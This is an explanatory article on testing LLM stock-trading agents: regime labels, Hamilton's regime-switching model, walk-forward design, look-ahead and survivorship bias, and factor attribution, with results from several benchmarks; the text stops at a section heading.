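The simplest rule for classifying a period uses the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large US companies. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) call a calendar year a bull year if the index gained at least 20% between the first and last trading day, a bear year if it lost at least 20%, and a sideways year otherwise.

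The 20% rule can put very different markets in the same class. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on three US periods chosen for their contrast. The last column of the table applies the rule to each period.

| Period | Return of an S&P 500 fund | Maximum drawdown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | 33.7% | Sideways |
| 2022 | −18.6% | 24.5% | Sideways |
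| January 2 to November 11, 2026 | +12.1% | 8.9% | Sideways |

A rule based on the fall from the last peak would identify a bear market in both 2020 and 2022. In 2020 the fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, then reached a new high by August. Wang's agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak on February 19, 14% at the low on March 23 and 42% at the end of June, so they sold during the crash and missed much of the recovery. A developer who gives the whole year one label averages the agents' results across the crash and the recovery, and can overlook how they traded in each.

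Labels near the threshold can also depend on the starting day. The S&P 500 rose 19.7% from its close on January 2, 2009 to the end of that year, which makes 2009 a sideways year. If the return is measured from the last close of 2008, as is usual, the gain is 23.5% and 2009 is a bull year.

Studies with shorter windows use much lower thresholds. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which introduced the KTD-FIN benchmark for Chinese stocks, uses ten windows of about 43 trading days. It labels a window with a return of −6.5% a "monotone bear" and one with a return of +24.3% an "explosive bull". A claim that an agent survived a bear market may therefore refer to a 6.5% loss or to a year like 2008, when the S&P 500 lost more than a third of its value. Such a claim should include the index's return and drawdown.

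### Labels based on volatility

Volatility labels are based on the size of daily price moves, regardless of direction. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.8% in calm markets and 2.0% in turbulent ones (12.7% and 31.7% annualized). A developer could calculate the standard deviation over the latest 20 trading days and call the market turbulent when it exceeds 1.4%. The threshold has to come from the training period, because one based on the test period would depend on how turbulent that period turned out to be.

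The 20-day window reacts slowly when the market changes. If a 3% fall follows 19 ordinary calm days, the 20-day figure rises only from 0.8% to about 1.03%, and the label stays calm. The figure passes 1.4% only after about eight days of typical turbulent moves. A shorter window reacts faster, but a single large move can then change the label.

### Hamilton's regime-switching model

A hidden Markov model replaces the fixed window with a daily probability that the market is in each regime. The economist James Hamilton developed the version most common in economics and explains it in *Regime-Switching Models* (2005). The model assumes that the market is always in one of a few regimes that nobody can observe directly. Each regime has its own distribution of returns, and the chance of moving to another regime depends only on the current one.

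With two regimes, the daily update has two steps. Let q be yesterday's probability of turbulence. Before today's return arrives, the probability for today is

prior = (1 − q) × chance of moving from calm to turbulent + q × chance of staying turbulent.

If these chances are 2% and 95%, and q is 3.2%, the prior is about 5%. The model then compares how likely today's return, r, is under each regime:

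updated probability = prior × f(r | turbulent) ÷ [prior × f(r | turbulent) + (1 − prior) × f(r | calm)].

Here f is the height of the bell curve for that regime. With an average return of zero and a standard deviation of σ, it is

f(r) = exp(−r² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π)).

Suppose the market falls 3%. With the volatilities above, f is 0.0648 for the turbulent regime and 0.00044 for the calm one, so a fall of this size is about 147 times as likely in a turbulent market. The updated probability is

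0.05 × 0.0648 ÷ (0.05 × 0.0648 + 0.95 × 0.00044) = 0.885.

A single 3% fall therefore raises the probability of turbulence from 5% to about 88%, while a 2% fall would raise it only to 23%. A 3% rise has the same effect as a 3% fall because this version distinguishes the regimes by volatility alone. The S&P 500's 9.5% gain on April 9, 2025 would count as strong evidence of turbulence.

The probability can also drop quickly. On the day after the 3% fall, the prior is 84%. If the market doesn't move that day, the updated probability is 68%, and a second flat day lowers it to 43%. A developer who labels the market turbulent when the probability is above 50% would have changed the label twice in three days.

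The developer has to estimate the volatilities and the chances of switching. Hamilton's method picks the values that make the observed returns most likely. Most applications use only two or three regimes because, as Hamilton notes, data often contain few switches, which makes more detailed models hard to estimate accurately.

### Labels made with hindsight and labels available on the day

The calculation above gives a filtered probability, which uses only returns up to the current day. Researchers can later calculate a smoothed probability, which also uses the returns that followed. If the market calmed down immediately after the 3% fall, the smoothed probability for that day would be lower than 88%.

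Smoothed probabilities and calendar-year labels can be used to sort the results of a finished test, but not to guide trades, because they use later data. An investor in March 2022 did not know how the year would end. If a prompt tells the agent that it is in a bear year, or if the developer reduces position sizes in years that later turned out badly, the test has look-ahead bias even if the model has memorized nothing.

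A filtered probability also leaks future information if the model's parameters or the scaling of its inputs come from the full test period, as *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) points out. For example, the turbulent volatility of 2.0% may come from a crash halfway through the test. The developer should estimate that volatility from earlier data before applying the daily update.

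Market regimes are harder to label as they happen than afterward. *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) reports that regimes inferred in real time usually switch about twice as often as regimes fitted to past data, even though its method discourages switching. The paper also reports that people and models alike typically need several weeks of negative returns to confirm a bear market.

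Regime labels can be useful even when they arrive late. In *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024) tested a strategy that held a share index in favorable regimes and safe assets in unfavorable ones. They used US, German and Japanese indices from 1990 to 2023 and applied each signal only after an extra day's delay. They re-estimated a hidden Markov model daily on the previous 3,000 trading days, but preferred a jump model, which penalizes every change of regime. The jump model's labels improved annual returns by about 1% to 4% after trading costs, and drawdowns were smaller than with buy-and-hold.

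Hindsight labels also help researchers pick test dates. *EvolveTrade* (2026) tests an agent on three separate months after each model's cutoff. For GPT-5-mini, these are January 2025 (which the paper labels sideways), April 2025 (a fall with recovery) and September 2025 (a rise). For Gemini-2.5-Flash, they are November 2025 (falling), February 2026 (sideways) and April 2026 (rising). Choosing months in hindsight is legitimate if the researchers fix them before seeing the agent's results. However, it favors months that are easy to label and skips the transitions a continuous test would include, when an agent may still be trading as if the previous regime held.

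### The walk-forward procedure

Walk-forward testing keeps the dates in order while reusing a long history. One round has five steps.

1. Fit the adjustable parts, such as a trading network or the regime model, on the earliest block of data.
2. Choose among prompts, memory settings and risk limits on the next block.
3. Freeze everything and write down the model version, the prompt, the contents of memory and the measure that will decide the outcome.
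4. Test once on the block after that, and keep the result whatever it is.
5. Roll all the blocks forward and repeat. Data from the finished test may now help to fit or choose the next version.

*From Knowing to Doing* follows the first four steps with its traditional models, training them on data from 2008 to 2022, validating them on data from 2023 and testing them on data from January 2024 to April 2026. *SHARP* (2026) adds the fifth step, with a rolling test of an LLM trading agent from April 2025 to March 2026.

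Developers often break the rule against choosing settings by their test results. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that FinMem's developers had picked its risk setting by the highest return in the test period. The developers had also repeated their runs five times, but that doesn't undo the selection, because a setting that suited those months by luck will do well in every repeat.

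A different version of the agent trades in each block, so the combined result of several rounds measures a procedure, such as "refit every January", rather than any single version. A developer who plans to deploy one version without refitting it needs to know how that version performs in later blocks as well as in its own block.

Walk-forward testing can't keep later data out of an LLM agent the way it can with older trading models. The developer can refit the agent's small parts on data up to 2010, but the LLM's weights still come from pretraining that ended years later. A separate date-limited model for each block would solve this, but Xu and colleagues point out that the model then changes along with the market, which makes the results harder to compare.

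The blocks also need gaps between them. If the developer scores each decision by its return over the next 20 trading days, the scores for the last 20 days of the choosing block depend on prices in the test block. This overlap misled some of the agents in the obfuscated-data study by Bencsik and colleagues. The developer can fix it by dropping those decisions or starting the test 20 trading days later. Inputs don't need a gap, because an investor would already have had the earlier prices. Wang, for example, supplies two years of them so that a 200-day average is available on the first day.

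The same ordering has to hold within a day. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after a headline about good results and bets against it after a headline about bad ones. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 0.067% when headlines were released at their actual publication time and trades were made from the next open. The gap came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close, which the date-matched version had traded on before they were published. *SHARP* allows news until 23:59 UTC, three to four hours after New York trading normally ends, so its cutoff prevents look-ahead only if orders fill on a later day.

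### Past index members and delisted stocks

A list of today's large companies contains information about the past, because only companies that did well or survived are on it. Using such a list in a backtest causes survivorship bias. Suppose an investor could have bought ten stocks, nine of which gained 10% while one went bankrupt and lost everything. The average return was −1%, but if the data vendor has removed the bankrupt company, a backtest would show +10%.

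Wang's data show how much a stock list can affect results. The benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today, and the table compares holding equal amounts of each with holding an S&P 500 fund.

| Period | 56 stocks | S&P 500 fund | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +40.1% | +17.2% | +22.9 |
| 2022 | −12.4% | −18.6% | +6.2 |
| 2026, to November 11 | +11.4% | +12.1% | −0.7 |

Part of the difference comes from weighting the stocks equally, but the advantage is largest in the oldest period, which is the pattern hindsight would produce. The bias therefore distorts comparisons between regimes as well as the overall return. Memorized history has a similar effect, since it also makes an agent look better in older tests.

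To avoid this bias, the developer takes the index's members on the first day of each test block and keeps them in the data even if they later leave the index. When a company disappears, the simulation records what shareholders received, which may be nothing. The eligibility rules must also use only past information. FinCon's developers required more than 800 news articles per company over the training and test periods combined, so a company could qualify because of coverage it received during the test. Xu and colleagues found that none of the 14 applicable papers reconstructed past membership or handled exits in its backtests.

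### Twenty years of tests in FINSABER

FINSABER, the framework that Li and colleagues introduced with their 20% rule, handles stock selection much more carefully. It covers 2004 to 2024 and uses past S&P 500 membership, including delisted companies. For the main test, the researchers rolled a one-year test window forward a year at a time and allowed strategies up to two years of earlier data for training. Four methods picked the stocks at the start of each window:

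| Selection method | Stocks it favors | Different stocks over all windows |
|---|---|---|
| Random five | None in particular | 91 |
| Momentum | Recent winners | 84 |
| Low volatility | Those with the smallest price swings | 63 |
| FinCon's selection agent | High Sharpe ratios and low correlation with other stocks | 80 |

Two LLM agents, FinMem and FinAgent, then decided when to buy and sell each stock. The researchers compared them with buy-and-hold, simple trading rules, statistical forecasts and reinforcement learning. Each strategy traded every stock separately, so the Sharpe ratios are averages across single stocks and would probably be higher for a combined portfolio.

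On randomly chosen stocks, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On recent winners, the ratios were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03 respectively. FinAgent earned the highest annual return on recent winners, 13.95% against 9.92% for buy-and-hold, but its returns varied too much for a good Sharpe ratio.

Li and colleagues also averaged the Sharpe ratios by type of year. They refer to three selection methods in this analysis, although they describe four.

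| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The earlier claim that LLM agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones rests on these ratios. The evidence for falling markets is thin. Applying the paper's rule to the S&P 500's closing prices from 2004 to 2023 gives four bull years (2013, 2019, 2021 and 2023), 15 sideways years and one bear year, 2008. The index fell 19.95% between the first and last close of 2022, just short of the 20% threshold for a bear year. The paper's bear-market charts also come only from 2008. The bear-market ratios therefore describe how two agents traded a limited set of stocks in one financial crisis.

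The paper reports a worse bear-market ratio for FinAgent (−0.38) than for buy-and-hold (−0.28), which contradicts its further claim that FinAgent halved the shortfall relative to buy-and-hold. The closest supported claim is that FinAgent's ratio was less than half as negative as FinMem's.

Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 whose training data covers nearly the whole test period. Li and colleagues argue that memorized data could only have helped the agents, so their failure to beat simple strategies is still evidence against them. This argument is reasonable for the overall comparison but less reassuring for the comparison between regimes, since the model may have memorized more about a famous crash than about an ordinary year.

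The results for Wang's newer models support only half of the conclusion about regimes. From January to November 2026 the models earned between −0.6% and 8.1% on average, while the S&P 500 fund earned 12.1%, so they were still cautious in a rising market. In 2022 their average returns ranged from −8.4% to +1.4%, while the fund lost 18.6%. They held only 44% of their money in stocks that year, so they weren't too aggressive, but their smaller losses don't show that they predicted the fall. The studies differ in too many ways, including the crisis, the models and the freedom to hold a whole portfolio, to tell which difference mattered.

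FINSABER also provides a widely repeated example of how fragile short tests are. The FinMem paper reported a 23% gain on Microsoft from October 2022 to April 2023, which Li and colleagues contrast with a 22% loss over a period ending two months later. The second figure comes from the FinCon paper, so the two experiments may differ in more than their dates. When Li and colleagues reran the original period, FinMem lost 7% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 13% with GPT-4o, so the choice of model changed the return by 20 percentage points over the same dates.

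### Minimum standards for a test

*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) reviews 12 multi-agent LLM systems, with FinMem and FinAgent as single-agent comparisons, and proposes five minimum standards. The table applies these standards to FINSABER and Wang's benchmark, which have nearly opposite strengths.

| Standard | FINSABER | Wang |
|---|---|---|
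| Test dates after the model's training, or a test of the effect of memory | No | Only part of the data is after the cutoffs; masked and unmasked runs for the rest |
| Stocks from the index's membership at the time | Yes | No, today's large companies |
| Several windows that don't overlap, with a measure of variation | One-year windows | Three periods, with repeated runs for some models |
| Returns after commissions, half the bid-ask spread and market impact | Commissions only | Yes, with estimated costs |
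| More than one market regime, or a deliberate stress test | Yes, but one bear year | Yes |

Nguyen and Pham scored the eight systems that had published performance figures, and none met more than two standards. FinCon, HedgeAgents, FinAgent and QuantAgents met two; TradingAgents, ContestTrade and FinVision met one; and FinMem met none. These scores involve judgment. For example, Nguyen and Pham credit TradingAgents only with controlling for memorized data, but Xu and colleagues found no disclosure about the model's memory in that paper.

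TradingAgents shows why tests should cover more than one market regime. It reports annualized Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon from January to March 2024. A ratio of 5.60 means that the average daily return above the risk-free rate was about 35% of its standard deviation. The test covered only 61 trading days, too few for a precise estimate, and the S&P 500 rose about 10% that quarter. Annualizing the ratio assumes that the rest of the year would have been equally favorable.

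Nguyen and Pham attribute the ratios to rallies in all three stocks, but Apple's shares fell about 11% that quarter. A falling stock in a rising market shows how an agent handles bad news about one company, but not how it handles a crash, when most stocks fall together and the agent can't escape by switching to another one. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction and require separate results for at least two defined periods. They write that four papers meet this requirement, but their table counts six because it includes FinCon and TiMi, which they describe in the text as only partly meeting it. Eight of the ten papers with real prices and complete dates had no continuous test as long as a year.

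It is hard to test an agent only on data its model can't remember from training and also cover different market regimes. Nguyen and Pham suggest 500 trading days across rising, falling and sideways markets. If all of those days must come after the model's training cutoff, testers have to wait about two years from that date.

### A test calendar for one agent

Suppose a developer in early December 2026 wants to judge an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025. The agent trades S&P 500 stocks, and the developer scores its decisions by their returns over the next 20 trading days. The calendar below uses market descriptions from *EvolveTrade* and Wang for the months they cover.

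| Dates | Use | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to January 2025 | Fit the regime model; run masked stress tests | Crashes of 2008 and 2020, fall of 2022 |
| February 2025 | Leave unused as a margin after the cutoff | |
| March to June 2025 | Choose the prompt, memory settings and risk limits | Fall and recovery in April |
| July 2025 | Gap | |
| August to December 2025 | First test | Rise in September, fall in November |
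| January 2026 | Gap | |
| February to June 2026 | Second test | Sideways in February, sell-off in March, rise in April |
| July 2026 | Gap | |
| August to October 2026 | Third test | Label after the test |

The developer should first quiz the model to check that its knowledge ends by January 2025, and move the calendar later if it doesn't. Each gap contains at least 20 trading days. The last test stops in October because the outcomes of its final decisions are not complete until the end of November. Before the second and third tests, the developer may revise the agent using all earlier results since March 2025, then freeze it again. The stock list for each test comes from the index's membership on the test's first day.

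During the tests, the agent may receive the filtered probability of turbulence, calculated with parameters fitted on data up to January 2025. The developer calculates smoothed labels only after October 2026 and uses them to sort the finished results by regime. For each regime, the report should give the number of days and the return and drawdown of both the agent and buy-and-hold. Results from 2008, 2020 and 2022 go in a separate table, because masking may not stop the model from using memorized information about those years.

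This design still has one leak, because the developer knows what happened in 2025 and 2026 and may unintentionally write a prompt that suits those markets. Only freezing the agent before the test dates occur prevents this.

The three tests cover 13 months with several changes of direction, but none of those months was part of a fall of 20% or more. Good results would support a claim about ordinary rises and short sell-offs, while a claim about long bear markets would have to rely on the masked stress tests. Changing the model would weaken even the narrower claim. Suppose the developer switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a stated cutoff of February 2026, and left March as a margin. Only six of the 13 months would remain usable, and the developer would lose both the fall of November 2025 and the sell-off of March 2026.

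## Separating trading skill from market exposure

Testing an agent in several kinds of market shows how much it earned in each, but not whether the returns came from skill or market exposure. Suppose an agent has no skill and always holds volatile stocks, so its beta is 1.5. Ignoring the risk-free rate, it earns 30% when the market rises 20%, beating the index by 10 points. When the market falls 20%, it loses 30% and trails by 10 points. Its alpha is zero in both periods, but a developer who compares them may conclude that a skilled agent has stopped working and waste effort refitting it. An unskilled agent with a beta of 0.5 gives the opposite impression because it trails the index when the market rises and beats it when the market falls.

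Return attribution divides a return into the parts that came from market exposures and the part left over. Only the leftover part can be evidence that the agent picks stocks well.

### Regression on the market and other factors

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, introduced the regression behind alpha and beta to estimate how much a manager's forecasts add to a fund's returns, and applied it to 115 mutual funds. The regression's only factor is the market. With all returns measured above the risk-free rate, the estimate of beta is the covariance of the portfolio's and the market's returns divided by the variance of the market's return. Alpha is the portfolio's average return minus beta times the market's average return. If the market averaged 1.0% a month and an agent with a beta of 1.5 averaged 1.4%, the agent beat the market, but its alpha is 1.4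 − 1.5 × 1.0 = −0.1% a month, which means it earned less than its market exposure would predict.

An agent can also favor a style, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners, and earn that style's return. A multi-factor regression adds a term for each style's return, which is usually the return of one group of stocks minus that of another, such as recent winners minus recent losers.

These regressions are easy to run because they need only the portfolio's daily returns. But they normally estimate one beta for the whole period, even though an agent may hold mostly stocks in January and mostly cash in March.

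### A daily split based on holdings

KTD-FIN, the Chinese benchmark introduced in *From Knowing to Doing*, uses the agent's holdings instead. Each day it fits a regression across all the stocks the agent could have bought:

rᵢ = f + xᵢ₁λ₁ + … + xᵢₖλₖ + eᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the day's return on stock i, and f is the return common to all stocks. The exposure xᵢ₁ measures how strongly the stock has the first style, using only earlier data, and λ₁ is that style's return on the day. The residual eᵢ is the part of the return specific to the stock. Multiplying each term by the agent's holding in each stock and summing across stocks gives the common, style and stock-selection parts of the agent's return.

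Take four stocks and a single style, momentum, with an exposure of +1 for recent winners and −1 for recent losers.

| Stock | Exposure | Return | Common + style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4% | 1% + 2% | +1% |
| B | +1 | +2% | 1% + 2% | −1% |
| C | −1 | 0% | 1% − 2% | +1% |
| D | −1 | −2% | 1% − 2% | −1% |

The common return was 1%, the average across stocks, and momentum returned 2% per unit of exposure. An agent with 80% of its money in B and the rest in cash earned 0.8 × 2 = 1.6%. Of this, 0.8 points are common, 1.6 are style and −0.8 are selection. The agent beat the average stock by 0.6 points only because it held a recent winner on a day when recent winners did well, and it picked the worse stock within that group.

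### Ten models on Chinese stocks

KTD-FIN ran ten LLM agents on the stocks of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. Each agent started with 1 million yuan and could buy stocks but not bet against them. The agents received prices, volumes and indicators calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Orders filled at the next day's open, with trading costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. The test masked names and dates.

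The attribution uses nine styles, including momentum, recent volatility, liquidity and closeness to the 52-week high. The developers screened them on pre-test data so that no style largely duplicated the others. The table gives the results in percent.

| Agent | Leaderboard return | Common | Style | Stock selection | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
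| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | +53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | +48.6 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9 | | | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | +33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | +23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | +18.6 |
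| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | +5.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Five agents beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection, and its gain of 0.2 points over 27 months is effectively zero. Every agent gained between 47 and 71 points from common and style exposure, including Kimi-K2.6, which lost a quarter of its money. The paper concludes that exposure explains most of what the agents earned. However, the differences between agents come mainly from selection, which varies by 78 points, while the common part varies by 13 and the style part by 17.

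The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most. Their annual turnover, the sum of all changes in portfolio weights, was 73 to 101 times the portfolio, compared with 14 to 44 for the other six. At an average cost of 0.10% per trade, a turnover of 100 costs about 10% of the portfolio a year. The attribution formula leaves out these costs, so they probably add to the selection losses.

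On average, the LLM agents leaned heavily toward stocks that had been rising during the trading day and somewhat toward volatile ones. These style leanings were profitable in this period, and Qwen3.6-Plus earned 29 points from style. It could lose those gains in a market where the same styles did poorly, even if the agent itself didn't change.

These results support only the claim that these ten models couldn't pick Chinese stocks from anonymous price data. Klement (2026) takes them as evidence for the broader claim in the title of *AI cannot pick stocks*. An analyst without company names, news or accounts might not do well either.

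### Why the two totals differ

The leaderboard compounds daily returns, while the attribution adds them up. A portfolio that gains 10% and then loses 10% has lost 1%, but its daily returns add up to zero. The gap grows with volatility, which helps explain how the parts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's return can add up to 18.6% when its portfolio gained only 1.4%.

Compounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.5. In a single run, daily returns that add up to 36.9% can compound to at most 44.6% (e^0.369 − 1), but its leaderboard return is 61.3%. The attribution averages several seeds, so the leaderboard may show a different run, or an average raised by one very good run. GPT-5.5 ranks second by leaderboard return but fifth by the sum of its parts. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to subtract the index's 36.9% from the sums in the last column.

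### How the masks changed the agents' behavior

KTD-FIN has four masking levels: real names and dates, hidden names, hidden dates, and both hidden. Step-3.5-Flash, the only model tested on every combination of mask, task and test window, explained its trades differently at each level. With everything visible, its reasons for buying the chipmaker SMIC included a jump on October 18, a date not in its input. With names hidden, it wrote that one stock's "valuation is now elevated", although it had no valuation data. With both hidden, it cited only ranks, returns and volatility.

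In another task, the model received a list of stocks and no market data. It traded when the list showed the stocks' real names, losing 0.16%, and kept its money in cash when the names were masked.

The developers also had each of the ten models try to undo the mask on 200 randomly chosen cases, in exactly the form given to the agents.

| Task | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the stock | 3.0% | 0.3% |
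| Name it within five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date within 7 days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Date within 90 days | 45.7% | 24.7% |

No model identified both the stock (within five guesses) and the date (within 7 days) in more than 1.5% of cases. The mask therefore hides companies fairly well but the period less well. GLM-5.1 guessed the date to within 90 days in almost half of the cases, and an approximate date may be enough for a model to recall whether the market was rising.

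For three other models, the developers compared full masking with none in ten windows chosen to represent different market regimes.

| Model | Median return, unmasked | Median return, masked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% |

Masking names and dates lowered each model's return by 1.0 to 1.3 points, but it also changed how the models traded. Claude Opus 4.7 placed no orders on 20% of days without masking and on 2% with it, and its turnover more than tripled. The lower returns may therefore come from more trading as well as from the models being unable to use what they remembered. The median over ten windows doesn't show whether an agent did worse in windows when the market fell, but it does show how uneven the agents' gains were. GPT-5.5 typically lost a little in these windows of about two months, although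 it gained 61% over the full 27 months.

### Conventional models in the same market

The developers also tested 18 conventional prediction models over the same 27 months. These models had to cope with the same change in the market, and their training data ended in 2022, a year before the test. (The paper gives two different start dates for that data, one of them 2008.)

| | 18 conventional models | 10 LLM agents |
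|---|---|---|
| Best return | +86.6% | +85.3% |
| Median return | +55.3% | +39.1% |
| Worst return | +22.7% | −24.2% |
| Number that beat the index | 14 | 5 |
| Range of maximum drawdowns | 7% to 22% | 16% to 50% |

The market can't have changed so much after 2022 that older price patterns became useless. This weakens the explanation that the LLM agents failed because the market was unlike any before it. The conventional models may still have done worse than they would have before 2024, but there are no earnings figures here for that earlier period to compare against.

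The conventional models' lead may not come from stock-picking skill either. They strongly favored low-volatility stocks with good long-term momentum, which may have suited the period, and the attribution table covers only the LLM agents. The conventional models also followed a fixed rule that held the 20 stocks with the highest predicted returns and skipped trades that weren't worth the cost, while the LLM agents chose how many stocks to hold and how often to trade. Running the LLMs' stock rankings through the same rule would show how much of the gap comes from prediction and how much from portfolio management.

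### Ninety-one runs in three US markets

Wang studied the same question with US stock data from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Six models, from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, read prices and headlines and made trading decisions after every fifth market close. They could hold stock in up to ten of 56 large companies. Names and dates were masked in 48 of the 91 runs and visible in the rest.

The regression has four factors: the market, small companies, growth stocks and momentum. The table gives averages over the masked runs, with returns in percent and alpha in percent per year.

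| Model | 2022 return | Beta | Alpha | 2026 return | Beta | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −3.7 | 0.29 | −3.0 | +7.8 | 0.35 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.4 | 0.46 | −8.9 | +6.3 | 0.70 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −5.3 | 0.58 | −1.0 | +7.2 | 0.59 | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.4 | 0.55 | −0.5 | +8.1 | 0.59 | +1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +1.4 | 0.01 | 0.0 | +2.4 | 0.23 | −3.2 |
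| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.6 | 0.25 | +2.7 | −0.6 | 0.19 | −8.7 |
| S&P 500 fund | −18.6 | | | +12.1 | | |

Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best return in the falling market of 2022 because it hardly took part, making only four trades all year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a beta of 0.55, so the market's fall should have cost it about 10%, but it broke even. A one-factor regression would probably have shown a large alpha, but the four-factor regression attributes nearly all of the difference to the agent's other exposures. Most of the agents leaned away from growth stocks, which helped them in 2022 but earned them little in 2026. In 2020, the agents that leaned toward growth did best.

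No run had a statistically significant alpha, but a typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. The average over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. The stock list contained only companies that are large today, which should have made the agents' results look better, so an average below zero is fairly strong evidence that they added nothing.

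Wang also tested stock selection without a factor model, by swapping the stock in each trade for a random one from the same sector on the same day. An unskilled agent should rank at the 50th percentile of such swaps on average, and the agents' trades ranked at the 54th. When the swaps replaced every holding in the portfolio, the agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile. Over the twenty trading days after a trade, the stocks they bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.01%, and the stocks they sold beat it by 0.94%.

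Showing the agents real names mostly changed how much stock they held. Their beta rose by 0.21 on average, and rose in 38 of 43 pairs of runs. Their returns rose by 1.3 points, but the number of significant alphas did not increase. Someone making a before-and-after comparison of raw returns could mistake the extra market exposure for memory.

One of the paper's headline findings, that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent, doesn't meet the paper's own standard. The rule beat every agent in 2020 (+67.4%) and 2026 (+19.0%), but not in 2022, when it lost 5.9%. The paper gives no alpha for the rule, so the rule's lead may also come from market exposure.

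In both benchmarks, market exposure accounts for most of what LLM agents earn, and their stock picking adds little or nothing. In the Chinese benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 lost about 35 points a year to stock picking, far more than the average in the US runs. The Chinese benchmark let agents trade every day and put all their money in one stock, while the US one limited them to weekly decisions. The markets, models and inputs also differed, so the difference in trading limits is only one possible reason for the larger loss.

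### Evidence for stock-picking skill

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Starting in April 2025, they had an LLM search the web every night and score each stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. The LLM could not have memorized the outcomes, because they had not happened yet. By January 2026, a portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks had gained about 50%, while the index had gained 26%. The lowest-scoring stocks did not do significantly worse than expected given their exposures.

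The paper's text gives a six-factor alpha of 0.184% a day (t = 2.46), but its regression tables give 0.334% (t = 2.96). The t-statistic is alpha divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 count as significant. Either alpha would be very large over a year. The tables cover only 158 days in a strongly rising market, so they don't show whether the skill would persist in a falling one. Still, the result is a reason not to generalize from the two benchmarks. This LLM could look for information on its own, whereas the benchmark agents received a fixed set of inputs.

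### How the choice of factors changes alpha

Alpha is the return that the chosen factors don't explain, so a study that controls for few factors tends to find more of it. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which trains an LLM to choose among trading signals, reports an alpha of 20.2% a year on the CSI 300, but its regression controls only for company size. KTD-FIN controlled for nine style factors on the same index and found almost no positive return from stock selection. The two studies also differ in their systems and dates, but the 20.2% could come largely from exposure to momentum or low volatility.

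Changing the factors for a single portfolio gives a cleaner comparison. In *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* (2026), one strategy's alpha falls from 2.39% to 1.46% a year when the regression has five factors instead of three. Garyn-Tal and Lauterbach (2011) examined over 1,000 US mutual funds and found that the choice of regression strongly affected both the size of alpha and the ranking of the funds. But adding factors can also hide skill. If an agent discovers for itself that a style is about to earn high returns, a regression that includes that style counts none of the resulting gain as alpha.

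*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) tracked live recommendations on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. One policy bought on the combined signal of three LLMs and sold when one of them, DeepSeek, recommended selling. Its alpha was 4.90% per 20 days when measured against the Nasdaq-100 alone, but −0.67% when measured against six factors. The six-factor regression excluded calls affected by the October and November sell-off, so part of the change comes from the difference in dates.

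The same policy had a beta of 0.69 when Zhang scored each recommendation separately, and 1.63 when he scored the money invested. The first method treats every "sell" as a bet against the stock, which cancels much of the exposure from the "buys". But the policy's "sells" only closed positions it already held, so its money was in volatile stocks throughout. A developer who relied on the lower figure would badly underestimate the loss in a falling market.

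### When market timing looks like exposure

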